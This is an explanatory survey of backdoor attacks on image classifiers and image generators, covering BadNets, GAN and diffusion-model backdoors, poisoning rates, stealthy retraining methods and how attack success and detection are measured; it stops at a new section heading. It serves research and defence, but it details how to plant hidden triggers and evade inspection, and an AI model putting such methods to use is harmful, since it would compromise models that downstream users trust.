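# How backdoors in image generators differ from backdoors in classifiers: targets and measurement

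## Classifier backdoors and how they were first measured, 2017–2020

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone puts into a machine-learning model during training or by editing it afterwards. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, a word, an unusual character or a shift in random noise. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The target is the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The term comes from ordinary software, where a backdoor is malicious code that gives access to anyone who knows a secret such as a password. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) drew the parallel in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, writing that both kinds of system may behave normally until they receive the secret input.

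Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of road sign. Work on image generators, which produce pictures, followed a few years later. The standard measures date from the early work on classifiers and rely on checking a label. Much of the difficulty in measuring backdoors in generators arises because an attack produces a picture instead of a wrong label.

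### BadNets

In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) names BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who, because training a large network is expensive, sends the network's design to an outside firm, which returns the trained weights. The user does not fully trust the firm, so they test the model on held-back images and accept it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer therefore wants the model to pass this test but give chosen wrong outputs on images with the trigger. The test cannot reveal these wrong outputs because the held-back images do not contain the trigger.

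The user has fixed the model's design, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the classifier when the trigger appears. A single set of weights has to both classify images and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues showed that poisoned training data was enough to achieve this. They copied a share of the training images, stamped a small pattern on the copies, and added them to the training set with the labels the attacker wanted. During training, the network learned to associate the pattern with the false label.

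Gu and colleagues first tested their attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which an honestly trained network reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small group of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a different false one. On images without the trigger, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On triggered images, they counted any label other than the attacker's as an error, so a low error rate meant a successful attack. The highest rate among the 90 cases was 0.09%.

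A second set of trials used photographs of US traffic signs in three categories: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoor was meant to make the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Model | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
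|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow-square backdoor | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb backdoor | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower backdoor | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

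*BadNets* reported error rates. The term that became standard for measuring the attacker's success, attack success rate (ASR), appears in a paper by Chen and colleagues from the same year. They defined it as the probability that the model assigns the target label to a triggered input, and gave a value above 90% as an example of a high rate. Their attack on a face recognition system exceeded 90% with about 50 poisoned examples in a training set of about 600,000.

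Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, wrote the definition in a more exact form. Let f be the trained classifier, x a test image, y its true label, t the target label and T the operation that adds the trigger. Then

ASR = Pr( f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t )

In words, ASR is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target category, among the images that did not belong there to begin with. The companion number, clean accuracy, is the ordinary accuracy of the backdoored model on images without the trigger:

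Clean accuracy = Pr( f(x) = y )

The condition y ≠ t excludes images that already show the target category, since even a model with no backdoor would usually label them as the target. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten categories, and the target is "bird". An evaluator adds the trigger to every image. The backdoored model outputs "bird" for 855 of the 900 images that show something else, so the ASR is 855/900, or 95%. It also outputs "bird" for 97 of the 100 real birds, but including those images would barely change the result (952/1,000, or 95.2%). The effect is much larger for a model with no backdoor. If that model outputs "bird" for the same 97 real birds and for 9 other images by mistake, its ASR is 9/900, or 1%, but counting all 1,000 images would give 106/1,000, or 10.6%. With only three equally large categories, counting every image would give at least about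 a third.

Other authors guarded against the same error. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) averaged its success rate over all test digits except the target digit. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) added a baseline, the share of triggered images that a clean model places in the target category. But Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK*, defined ASR as the number of activations divided by the number of triggered inputs, which leaves open whether images of the target category should be counted.

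If the model in the example correctly labels 930 of the 1,000 images when they carry no trigger, its clean accuracy is 93%. This figure is informative only when compared with the clean accuracy of a model without a backdoor. Because it is an average, it can also hide a larger drop in one category. In the traffic-sign trials, the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over all clean signs but by 12 points on clean speed-limit signs, the target category. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) therefore reports a separate accuracy for clean images of the target category.

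### Why a label is easy to check

Chen and colleagues described the set of possible labels as finite and discrete. The target and the model's output are both labels from that set, so an attack succeeds when the two match. Evaluators don't have to judge how close an output came. If the target is "speed limit", a stop sign labelled "warning" is as much a failure as one labelled "stop". Two evaluators who test the same model on the same images will therefore count the same number of successes. Clean accuracy can be measured just as exactly, because every test image comes with its correct label.

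Classifier attacks vary in their targets. The all-to-all attack of Gu and colleagues makes the model label each triggered digit as the next one, so a 3 is labeled as a 4. The target depends on the true label, but an evaluator can still look it up, and the model gave the intended false label to more than 99% of triggered images. Their random-target attack on traffic signs aimed only to produce wrong answers, so they measured the model's accuracy on triggered images, which was 1.3%.

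The poisoned training images vary too. Turner and colleagues found that mislabelled examples stand out when they trained a classifier on a small trusted dataset and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were visibly mislabelled. Poisoning only correctly labelled images avoids this problem, but simply adding the trigger to them hardly worked. Even with a quarter of the images poisoned, only one category passed 50% attack success, because the network could recognise the objects without relying on the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore altered the images to make their content harder to classify. Their attack is harder to spot in the training data, but its success is calculated with the same formula as before.

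By 2024, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covered 20 classifier attacks. Their triggers can be visible or invisible, alter a corner of the image or all of it, and use the same pattern every time or a different one for each image. Every attack makes the classifier output a label from its list. Defences also came to rely on this list. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches label by label for a small pattern that would flip the model's output.

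Classifier backdoors were easy to measure, but researchers did not always report everything of interest. In the review by Abad and colleagues, roughly 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Only 9 of the 183 papers gave any result on how hard the attack was to notice. *BadNets* was still among the most frequently tested attacks.

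### How image generators work

A classifier takes a picture as input, while an image generator produces one from random numbers, usually called noise.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) generates an image in one pass. During training, one network produces images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves against the other. After training, the first network is used alone to turn a list of random numbers into an array of pixels. Similar lists produce similar images. Turner and colleagues, who used a GAN to alter their training images, could move in small steps from the numbers that produce a frog to those that produce a horse and get a series of images that changed gradually from one to the other.

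According to *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), training a diffusion model begins with repeatedly adding a little noise to a real image until only noise remains. The network learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, it starts from fresh noise and removes a little at each step, over 1,000 steps in the original method and about 50 in a later, faster one. Latent diffusion models do the same on a compressed version of the image, which another network then expands to full size.

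A text-to-image model also takes a prompt. Its text encoder converts the words into numbers, which steer the removal of noise at every step through cross-attention layers. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) expresses the output as a function of the text and the noise. The same prompt with different noise gives a different picture, so "a dog in a park" has no single correct result.

A trigger can enter through the starting noise or the prompt. In An and colleagues' example, a white square stamped onto the starting noise makes the model produce a fixed picture of a pink hat, while ordinary noise yields ordinary images. In a prompt, almost any text can be the trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests against attacks whose triggers include the sentence "I like this photo.", the words "beautiful cat", an invisible space and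 a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". For models that transform an existing picture, *BadBlocks* (2025) describes an attack in which the style of the input image is the trigger. Attacks also differ in which part of the system they alter. *BlackMirror* (2026) distinguishes attacks that retrain the text encoder, change the cross-attention layers or poison the text-image pairs used in training.

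### What a picture leaves open

A classifier backdoor has one type of target, a label. Lin and colleagues count five types for diffusion models: a fixed image, a pattern pasted into the image, an added object, an object swapped for another, and a style applied to the whole image. If the target is a fixed image, evaluators can still compare the output with it pixel by pixel. But a person or program has to judge whether an image shows a cat where the prompt called for a dog, or whether it looks enough like a Picasso. An attack may also partly succeed, for example if the cat appears but the park that the prompt also asked for is missing.

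Clean accuracy has no direct equivalent for image generators, because a prompt or noise sample does not come with a correct image. To check whether a backdoor has harmed ordinary output, researchers have had to compare whole sets of images, for example with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between the feature statistics of two sets.

A classifier's label often goes straight to another machine, but the person who typed a prompt into an image generator will usually look at the result. Whether that person notices a backdoor depends on the target as much as on the trigger. A pink hat in place of a requested landscape reveals the attack at once, while a change of breed in a picture of a dog may not. An attack can therefore have a high success rate even though the first user to see its output would report it.

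## The first backdoored image generators, 2020–2022

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, put backdoors into GANs and autoencoders, which take in a picture and return a copy of it. They described these as the first backdoor attacks on either type of model. They were not the first attacks on generative models in general, because Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, had already attacked generative models for self-driving cars.

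### Backdoor error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. The output should match the input, so every ordinary input has its own correct output, as in a classifier. Salem and colleagues used a coloured square in a corner of the input image as the trigger and tried two targets. One was the same fixed image for every triggered input. The other was the inverse of the input, similar to a photographic negative, so it varied with the input.

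In both cases the evaluator knows exactly which picture should appear. Instead of ASR, Salem and colleagues used what they called the backdoor error, the mean squared error (MSE), or average squared pixel difference, between the model's output and the target image over a set of triggered test images. A lower error means a more successful attack. To measure utility, they compared the MSE between ordinary images and their reconstructions with the same figure for a clean autoencoder. Their datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

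| Dataset | Backdoor error, fixed image | Backdoor error, inverse | Rise in error on ordinary images, fixed-image attack | Rise in error on ordinary images, inverse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 0 | 0.0107 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| CelebA | about 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

An MSE is harder to interpret than an ASR of 95% because it needs a baseline for comparison. On CelebA, the autoencoder with the inverse target had an error of 0.0031 when reproducing ordinary faces and 0.0036 when inverting triggered ones, so it did the second task almost as accurately as the first. The average also doesn't show how the error is distributed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 figure of 0.0107 could mean that every pixel is off by about a tenth of the range, or that a few outputs missed the target completely while the rest matched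 it.

### A distribution as the target

A GAN has no input picture to carry a trigger, so Salem and colleagues changed one number in the noise vector, the list of random numbers from which the GAN builds an image. They again used a fixed image as one target, and the MSE between it and the triggered outputs was about 0. Their other target was a distribution of images, such as handwritten digits, so each triggered noise vector produced a different picture of that kind. Because there was no single picture to compare against, they measured backdoor error with FID, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike.

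In the main experiments, the target images came from categories the GAN already produced: the digits 0 to 4 for MNIST, cars, birds and planes for CIFAR-10, and women for CelebA. Without the trigger, the backdoored GANs had FIDs of 4.4 on MNIST, 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CelebA. The first was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's, and the other two were about 1% and 2% better. Triggered images had a worse FID than images of the same categories from a clean GAN, though Salem and colleagues judged the values comparable.

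FID describes a set of images, so it cannot show whether the attack worked on any one of them. When the target was the digits 0 to 4, an ordinary digit classifier could have estimated the share of triggered images that showed one of the five. An experiment with a more distant target gives clearer evidence. Salem and colleagues made a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 photographs produce MNIST digits when triggered, and no ordinary output of that GAN would pass for a handwritten digit. The triggered images had an FID of 4.6, about 3.4% worse than a clean GAN's.

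Without the trigger, this GAN had an FID of 8.7, which Salem and colleagues reported as 1.6% worse than a clean GAN's. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, an FID of 8.7 was 1.25% better than the clean GAN's. The two clean GANs must therefore have differed by more than either backdoored GAN differed from its clean counterpart, so neither difference is good evidence that the backdoor harmed or helped ordinary output.

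Later work on GANs did not always adopt these measures. *VAGUEGAN* (2025) adds a small square to the generator's input image and reports an average brightness change of 0.0236 in the same region of the output. A clean generator would also score above zero if it carried part of the square through to its output, so this number means little without a clean model's score for comparison.

### Fidelity and stealth as distributions

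*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) defined the problem in general terms, and a short version appeared at a European security conference in 2022. Its scenario resembles the one in *BadNets*. Training StyleGAN, a large generator of human faces, took more than 40 days on a graphics processor, so a company may prefer to download a trained generator from a public collection. If it uses the generator's pictures to train other products and later learns of a backdoor, it may have to withdraw those products too.

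A generator G turns a noise vector z into an image G(z). The noise comes from a distribution P_sample, usually a standard normal distribution, and an honest generator's images follow the distribution of the training data, P_data. The attacker chooses two more distributions, P_trigger over noise vectors and P_target over images. Rawat and colleagues then set two objectives for the backdoored generator G*, where "~" means "follows the distribution":

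- Target fidelity: G*(Z*) ~ P_target when Z* ~ P_trigger. Triggered noise yields images from the target distribution.
- Attack stealth: G*(Z) ~ P_data when Z ~ P_sample. Ordinary noise yields images from the data distribution.

A fixed image is the case where P_target puts all its probability on one picture, so the definition covers both of the GAN targets in *BAAAN*. Fidelity replaces ASR, and stealth replaces clean accuracy. Stealth here refers only to the output on ordinary noise, but later authors also applied the word to the trigger, the triggered picture and the model's internals.

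The two distributions of images may be far apart, as when a generator of dinosaur cartoons produces offensive pictures, or they may overlap. Rawat and colleagues gave the example of a generator that should produce anonymised data but, when triggered, produces records of real people. Such an output could look ordinary and still be what the attacker wanted.

### Where a trigger can lie

The first proposition of Rawat and colleagues states what any such attack requires. Write supp(P) for the support of a distribution, which is roughly the set of values it can produce. Then fidelity requires

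|supp(P_trigger)| ≥ |supp(P_target)|

where the bars stand for the number of elements. A generator gives one image for each noise vector, so a single trigger vector can produce only a single picture, and an infinite family of target pictures needs infinitely many triggers.

The second part of the proposition applies when the target images and the ordinary images do not overlap. Perfect stealth then requires

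P_sample(supp(P_trigger)) = 0

Ordinary sampling must have zero probability of drawing a trigger. Otherwise, ordinary users would occasionally get a target image, and the generator's output would no longer follow P_data. The trigger can still be an unremarkable noise vector, because any single vector has probability zero under a normal distribution.

What the attacker needs depends on whether the trigger lies in the normal range of the noise. Salem and colleagues set one number in the noise vector to −100, a value that a standard normal distribution will practically never produce, so the attacker has to supply the noise. If the trigger lies in the normal range, the attacker may only need to know or guess the seed of the victim's random-number generator. Rawat and colleagues argued that the company could suffer even if nobody ever activated the backdoor, since discovering that its image generator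 can produce illegal or offensive images might make it shut the system down.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reaches a related result for generative models that take an input. If clean inputs never vary in some direction, an attack whose trigger shifts the input in that direction succeeds. For example, *BadNets* brightens the bottom right corner of MNIST images, which is dark in every original digit.

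### Why the target leaks, and why the leak is hard to find

Rawat and colleagues defined detection probability as the chance that ordinary noise produces an image outside the normal range of outputs:

Detection probability = Pr( G*(Z) ∉ supp(P_data) ), with Z ~ P_sample

Their second proposition is that this probability is greater than zero if the triggers lie within the support of the ordinary noise, every target image is at least some distance ε > 0 from every ordinary image, the generator is continuous, and every trigger produces a target image.

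A backdoor in a continuous generator cannot be perfectly stealthy if its trigger is a noise vector z* that produces a target image at least ε away from every ordinary image. By continuity, there is some distance δ such that every noise vector closer than δ to z* gives an image closer than ε to the target, which therefore cannot be an ordinary image. Ordinary sampling has a positive probability of drawing a vector from this neighbourhood, so a user who draws enough samples will eventually get one of these images.

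An attacker could avoid the leak by using a generator that is not continuous. Rawat and colleagues described one with a hidden switch that passes the trigger to a second network and everything else to a clean one. The probability of detecting this backdoor by inspecting the generator's pictures is exactly zero. Anyone who can examine the model's structure can easily spot the switch and the second network, but a user who reaches the generator only through a web service cannot examine it.

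For ordinary networks, the leak exists but may be far too rare to matter. Suppose the noise vector has d independent normal components, all components of the trigger are positive, and the leak is so large that every noise vector with only positive components produces an abnormal image. Each component is positive with probability 1/2, so the detection probability is

(1/2)^d = 2^−d

With d = 128, a common choice, the probability that a given image is abnormal is about 3 × 10^−39. A defender who inspected a million images would have a chance of about 3 × 10^−33 of seeing an abnormal one. Rawat and colleagues used d = 100 in their experiments, which gives a probability of about 8 × 10^−31 per image.

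### Why poisoning the training images worked badly

Rawat and colleagues first tried the method that had worked on classifiers, adding target images to the training set. They needed a share of at least 10% to reach reasonable fidelity, but stealth was then poor and training became unstable. Chen and colleagues had needed to poison only about one training example in 12,000 to attack face recognition.

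The difference comes from what a training example contains. A poisoned example for a classifier pairs the trigger with the target label, as *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes. The training set of a basic GAN holds only pictures. The noise is drawn afresh during training, so a poisoned picture has no input attached to it and cannot teach the generator which noise should produce it. With n ordinary and p target images, the generator should simply learn to produce a mixture, in which the target images have the share

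p / (p + n)

If 10% of ordinary outputs were target images, a user who looked at 20 outputs would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one. Models that learn from pairs of inputs and outputs do not have this limitation. In the conditional models that *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* covers, the attacker pairs a triggered input with an output from the target distribution. An attacker can do the same with the captions used to train text-to-image models.

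Rawat and colleagues therefore built both objectives into training, using three attacks. TrAIL trains a generator from scratch. ReD (retraining with distillation) starts from a clean generator and retrains it to reproduce its old outputs on ordinary noise and the target on the trigger. ReX (retraining with expansion) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds units to carry the backdoor. Neither ReD nor ReX needs the original training data.

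### Measuring fidelity, stealth and detection

In the main tests, the trigger was a single noise vector and the target was a single picture, an icon of a devil's face that looked nothing like the training images. Rawat and colleagues measured the results with four distances, each a sum of squared differences over the whole image.

| Measure | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Target Distortion | ‖G*(z_trigger) − x_target‖² | How far the triggered output is from the target. Low values mean high fidelity. |
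| Expected Distortion | Average of ‖G*(Z) − G(Z)‖² over ordinary noise | How much the backdoor changed ordinary outputs. Zero means perfect stealth. |
| Closest1M | Smallest ‖G*(z) − x_target‖² among 1 million ordinary samples | Whether random sampling comes near the target. Low values favour the defender. |
| ReconD | Smallest ‖G*(z) − x_target‖² that an optimiser can find over all z | Whether a deliberate search comes near the target. Low values favour the defender. |

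Under Expected Distortion, each ordinary input to a generator has something close to a correct answer: the picture the clean generator would have made from the same noise. It requires a clean original, so it applies to ReD and ReX but not to TrAIL or the attack in *BAAAN*, which train new generators. For these, Rawat and colleagues had to use FID and another score for whole sets of images. Closest1M and ReconD both assume that the defender knows the target picture, which a real defender often would not.

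On CIFAR-10, the results for the clean generator and the two retrained ones were as follows.

| Model | Target Distortion | FID | Expected Distortion | Closest1M | ReconD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 51.425 | 0 | 1078.2 | 263.19 |
| ReD | 0.0029 | 51.524 | 1.313 | 1069.1 | 0.0024 |
| ReX | 0.0030 | 51.625 | 0.0028 | 1078.2 | 362.50 |

Both attacks reproduced the devil's face almost perfectly and barely changed the FID. They differed more in Expected Distortion, with ReD altering ordinary outputs several hundred times as much as ReX. But ReD's value of 1.313 is small when spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

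A million random samples did not reveal the ReX or ReD backdoor. The nearest image from the ReX generator was exactly as far from the devil's face as the nearest from the clean generator, and the nearest from ReD was less than 1% closer. The other two attacks produced closer images on this dataset, with a nearest distance (Closest1M) of 857.1 for TrAIL and 337.3 for the attack of Salem and colleagues.

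The deliberate search found the ReD backdoor, reaching a distance of 0.0024 from the target. For ReX, it stopped at 362.50, further from the target than it got on the clean generator. Yet the trigger produces an image only 0.0030 from the target, so the true minimum is at most 0.0030. The high ReconD is therefore due to a failed search and is not evidence that the generator is clean. Rawat and colleagues suspected that the added units left the optimiser without a usable gradient. They found the backdoor with a modified search, but only by using knowledge of which weights the attacker had added.

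In the smaller models, ReX's added units left large blocks of zeros in the weight matrices, which a defender could see without generating any pictures. The plain search also found ReX in a variational autoencoder (a smaller type of generator) trained on MNIST, where ReconD fell to 0.0238. Rawat and colleagues concluded that no single inspection catches every attack.

### Removing a backdoor

Rawat and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors from their MNIST generators, using methods that included pruning, a defence from classifier research that switches off the least active units. A classifier's defender can tell when pruning has gone too far by checking accuracy on held-back images. A generator has no such accuracy, so they tracked the distortion measures instead. Switching off half the units in one layer changed ordinary outputs little but damaged the target in every model except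 the one built with the *BAAAN* method. In place of the target, the ReX generator produced a digit again, while ReD and TrAIL produced a distorted picture that was neither the devil's face nor a digit.

A second method was to train a new generator to imitate the suspect one on ordinary noise, so that it might not learn the response to the trigger. Target Distortion rose to about 2,300 for ReD and ReX, but only to 980 for TrAIL and 1,418 for the *BAAAN* method. The closest of a million images from a clean MNIST generator was 1,820 from the devil's face. The triggered outputs for TrAIL and *BAAAN* were closer than that, so some trace of the target probably remained.

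### Families of targets and a large generator

To test a target distribution, Rawat and colleagues made an MNIST generator produce pictures of clothing on a white background in response to an infinite set of triggers. Like Salem and colleagues, they had to measure fidelity with FID, where lower is better. Their ReD attack scored 0.974 and ReX 3.665, compared with 0.412 for a generator trained only on the clothing pictures. ReX was stealthier, with an Expected Distortion of 0.855 compared with 17.331 for ReD. FID and Expected Distortion have different units, so these figures alone cannot show which attack was better overall.

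Rawat and colleagues' largest test used StyleGAN, with a stop sign as the target. Adding the backdoor to a trained copy took less than a day of computing and enlarged the model by about 18%. The triggered output was recognisably a stop sign, with visible flaws in the centre of the sign and in the background. The flaws were already there when the researchers fed their encoding of the stop sign directly into the part of StyleGAN that draws the image, and adding the backdoor did not make the picture worse. They thought a better method of computing the encoding might reduce the flaws. When the input was ordinary noise, the backdoor changed pixel values by just over 2% on average.

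This model lacked the telltale blocks of zeros, and Rawat and colleagues thought that searching for the target picture was probably the only way left to detect the backdoor. The defender needs some idea of what the target looks like, because there is no list of possible hidden pictures to try in turn, as there is with a classifier's labels.

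## Fixed target images in diffusion models, 2022–2023

In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) made a diffusion model turn any number of different noise inputs into the same picture, whereas Rawat and colleagues had made a single noise vector produce one picture. They called the attack BadDiffusion and presented their work as the first study of backdoors in diffusion models, noting that an earlier attack on a text-to-image system had altered only its text encoder.

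As in *BadNets*, the user tests the model on ordinary inputs before accepting it, here by checking the quality of its pictures. The attacker also tests the model before releasing it, and accepts it if the distance between its triggered outputs and the target picture is below some limit.

### One picture from any triggered noise

In a diffusion model's starting noise, every colour value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The BadDiffusion trigger is a small picture g, such as a grey box, which the attacker adds to this noise:

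- Ordinary starting noise: x ~ N(0, I)
- Triggered starting noise: x ~ N(g, I)

The trigger shifts the mean of the pixels it covers and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The noise is still random, so triggered inputs differ, but the backdoored model should turn all of them into the target picture y. Rawat and colleagues used a single trigger vector, so they needed only one distance to measure fidelity. Here an evaluator has to sample triggered inputs and summarise the results.

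Chou and colleagues drew 10,000 triggered noises for each model, generated an image from each and reported the average MSE. For an output ŷ and a target y with n colour values each,

MSE(ŷ, y) = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072. The MSE depends on the scale of the pixel values. If one evaluator uses a range from 0 to 1 and another uses −1 to 1, the second will get an MSE four times as high for the same two pictures.

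As a check, they also computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM(a, b) = [(2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)]

μ is the mean pixel value of an image, σ² is its variance, and σₐ_b is the covariance of the two images. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the denominator away from zero. Software usually applies the formula to small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

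Two errors with the same MSE can have very different SSIM scores. Suppose an area of the target has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. Making every pixel brighter by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01 and an SSIM of about 0.98, because the pattern is unchanged. Random speckle with the same MSE lowers the SSIM to about 0.67.

### How much poisoning was enough

On CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues used two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, and five targets, including a shoe, a hat and a copy of the trigger itself. They concluded that a poison rate of 5% was enough in most of these settings. The table gives the lowest and highest averages over the ten pairs of trigger and target. The researchers created the backdoored models by fine-tuning a clean pretrained model on poisoned data.

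| Poison rate | Average MSE | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0.106–0.338 | below 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.051–0.166 | 0.27–0.65 |
| 10% | 0.0026–0.0095 | 0.92–0.99 |
| 20% | 0.00001–0.0007 | 0.99–1.00 |

The top row, for a clean model, is the baseline for the others. A clean model was not trained on the target, so its MSE is the distance between the target and ordinary pictures, which is about three times as large for the shoe as for the closest target. At a poison rate of 5%, triggered outputs were nearer the target than a clean model's outputs, but still not close to it. With the grey box as the trigger and the hat as the target, the MSE fell only from 0.241 to 0.158. The attack looks dependable from a rate of 10%, where all ten averages are below 0.01.

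The models that Chou and colleagues trained from scratch give better support for the 5% figure. They trained these models for 400 passes through the data instead of 50, and both targets they tried with the grey box had an average MSE below 0.00005 at a 5% poison rate.

The face experiments used CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, with a pair of eyeglasses as the trigger and a cat as the target. A poisoning rate of 20% was enough to reduce the MSE to 0.0033, compared with 0.385 for the clean model. With the grey box as the trigger and the hat as the target, the MSE was still 0.066 at 20%, and it took a rate of 30% to reach 0.001.

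### What an average hides

Like the backdoor error in *BAAAN*, an average MSE can hide complete failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average of 0.02 may mean that every output is slightly wrong, with pixels off by about 0.14 (the square root of 0.02). Or 90% of the outputs may match the target exactly while 10% are completely different pictures with an MSE of 0.2:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

An attacker would regard these results as very different. In the first, the trigger always works but produces a slightly degraded image. In the second, it produces a perfect image nine times out of ten and otherwise does nothing.

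Having both MSE and SSIM makes it possible to test the second explanation on the BadDiffusion results. Assume that a share p of the triggered outputs fail and are as far from the target as a clean model's pictures, while the rest are exact. For the grey box and the hat, a clean model has an MSE of 0.241 and an SSIM of almost 0, so the averages should be

MSE = 0.241p and SSIM = 1 − p

At a poison rate of 5%, the measured MSE of 0.158 implies that 66% of outputs failed, and the measured SSIM of 0.312 implies that 69% did. At a 10% rate, the two estimates are 2.9% and 3.3%. For the other nine pairs at the 5% rate, the estimates range from 30% to 74%, and the two estimates for each pair differ by at most 11 percentage points.

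This agreement suggests that the trigger mostly either worked or failed, and that it often failed at the 5% rate. Other mixtures of errors could produce similar averages, though. Checking the 10,000 separate distances would settle the question, and an evaluator has already computed them to take the average.

### Turning distance back into a success rate

BadDiffusion's success also depended on the sampler, the procedure for removing noise, which users can change without changing the model. With the stop sign as both trigger and target, at a poison rate of 10%, the average MSE was 0.0095 with the original sampler, DDPM. With DDIM, a faster sampler, it was 0.128, not far below the clean model's 0.148 under DDPM. Two other fast samplers gave 0.130 and 0.131. The weights were the same each time, so an attack success figure for a diffusion model depends on both the model and the sampler.

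*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) extended the attack to other samplers, other kinds of diffusion model, and text-to-image generation with a trigger in the prompt. The target was still a single fixed image. The researchers tested seven samplers in nine configurations on CIFAR-10 and found that a poison rate of about 10% was enough, twice the rate they had reported for BadDiffusion.

They kept the average MSE and added a second measure, which marks each output as a success if its distance from the target is below a threshold φ:

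success = 1 if MSE(ŷ, y) < φ, otherwise 0

The average of these marks over N triggered outputs is a share, like the ASR of a classifier attack:

ASR(φ) = (number of outputs with MSE below φ) / N

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of outputs with an MSE below a threshold, distinguishes two cases with the same average MSE of 0.02. If 10% of the outputs have an MSE of 0.2 and the rest are exact, the ASR is 90% for any threshold between 0 and 0.2. If every output has an MSE of 0.02, the ASR depends entirely on the threshold, and is 0% at 0.01 and 100% at 0.05.

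The evaluator's choice of φ determines how much a generated picture can differ from the target and still count as a success. The same limit may be strict for one target and loose for another. The average picture from a clean CIFAR-10 model had an MSE of 0.106 from the closest of the BadDiffusion targets and 0.338 from the shoe. A threshold of 0.15 would therefore count many ordinary pictures as successes for the closest target but few or none for the shoe. An evaluator can test a threshold by checking that ASR(φ) is close to zero for a clean model.

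Even without a threshold, a very low average puts a limit on the number of failures. MSE is never negative, so by Markov's inequality

share of outputs with MSE ≥ φ ≤ (average MSE) / φ

With φ = 0.05, the worst BadDiffusion average at a poison rate of 20% (0.0007) means that at most 1.4% of the outputs failed. At 10%, the worst average (0.0095) means that at most 19% failed. At 5%, every average is above 0.05, so the inequality gives no limit.

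### When ordinary prompts give the target too

For the text-to-image tests, Chou and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, on two sets of captioned pictures, one of faces and one of Pokémon characters. They tried ten caption triggers and left the text encoder unchanged. They applied both the average MSE and the thresholded measure to pictures generated from captions with and without the trigger.

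The comparison was necessary because some triggers barely changed the text encoder's representation of a caption. The researchers measured this change by the cosine similarity between the representations with and without the trigger. The more similar they were, the less the image model could distinguish them, and at the highest similarities it tended to produce the target equally often with or without the trigger. The word "anonymous" changed the representations of face captions a good deal and worked well as a trigger there, but it changed those of Pokémon captions little and worked badly. The made-up word "mignneko" changed both and worked on both.

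An evaluator who tested only captions containing the trigger could have recorded a high success rate for a model that drew the target image whether or not the trigger was present. Classifier researchers had a related problem when they counted images that already belonged to the target category as successes. In both cases, evaluators can interpret the success rate only by comparing it with how often the target appears without the trigger.

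### Classes of pictures as targets

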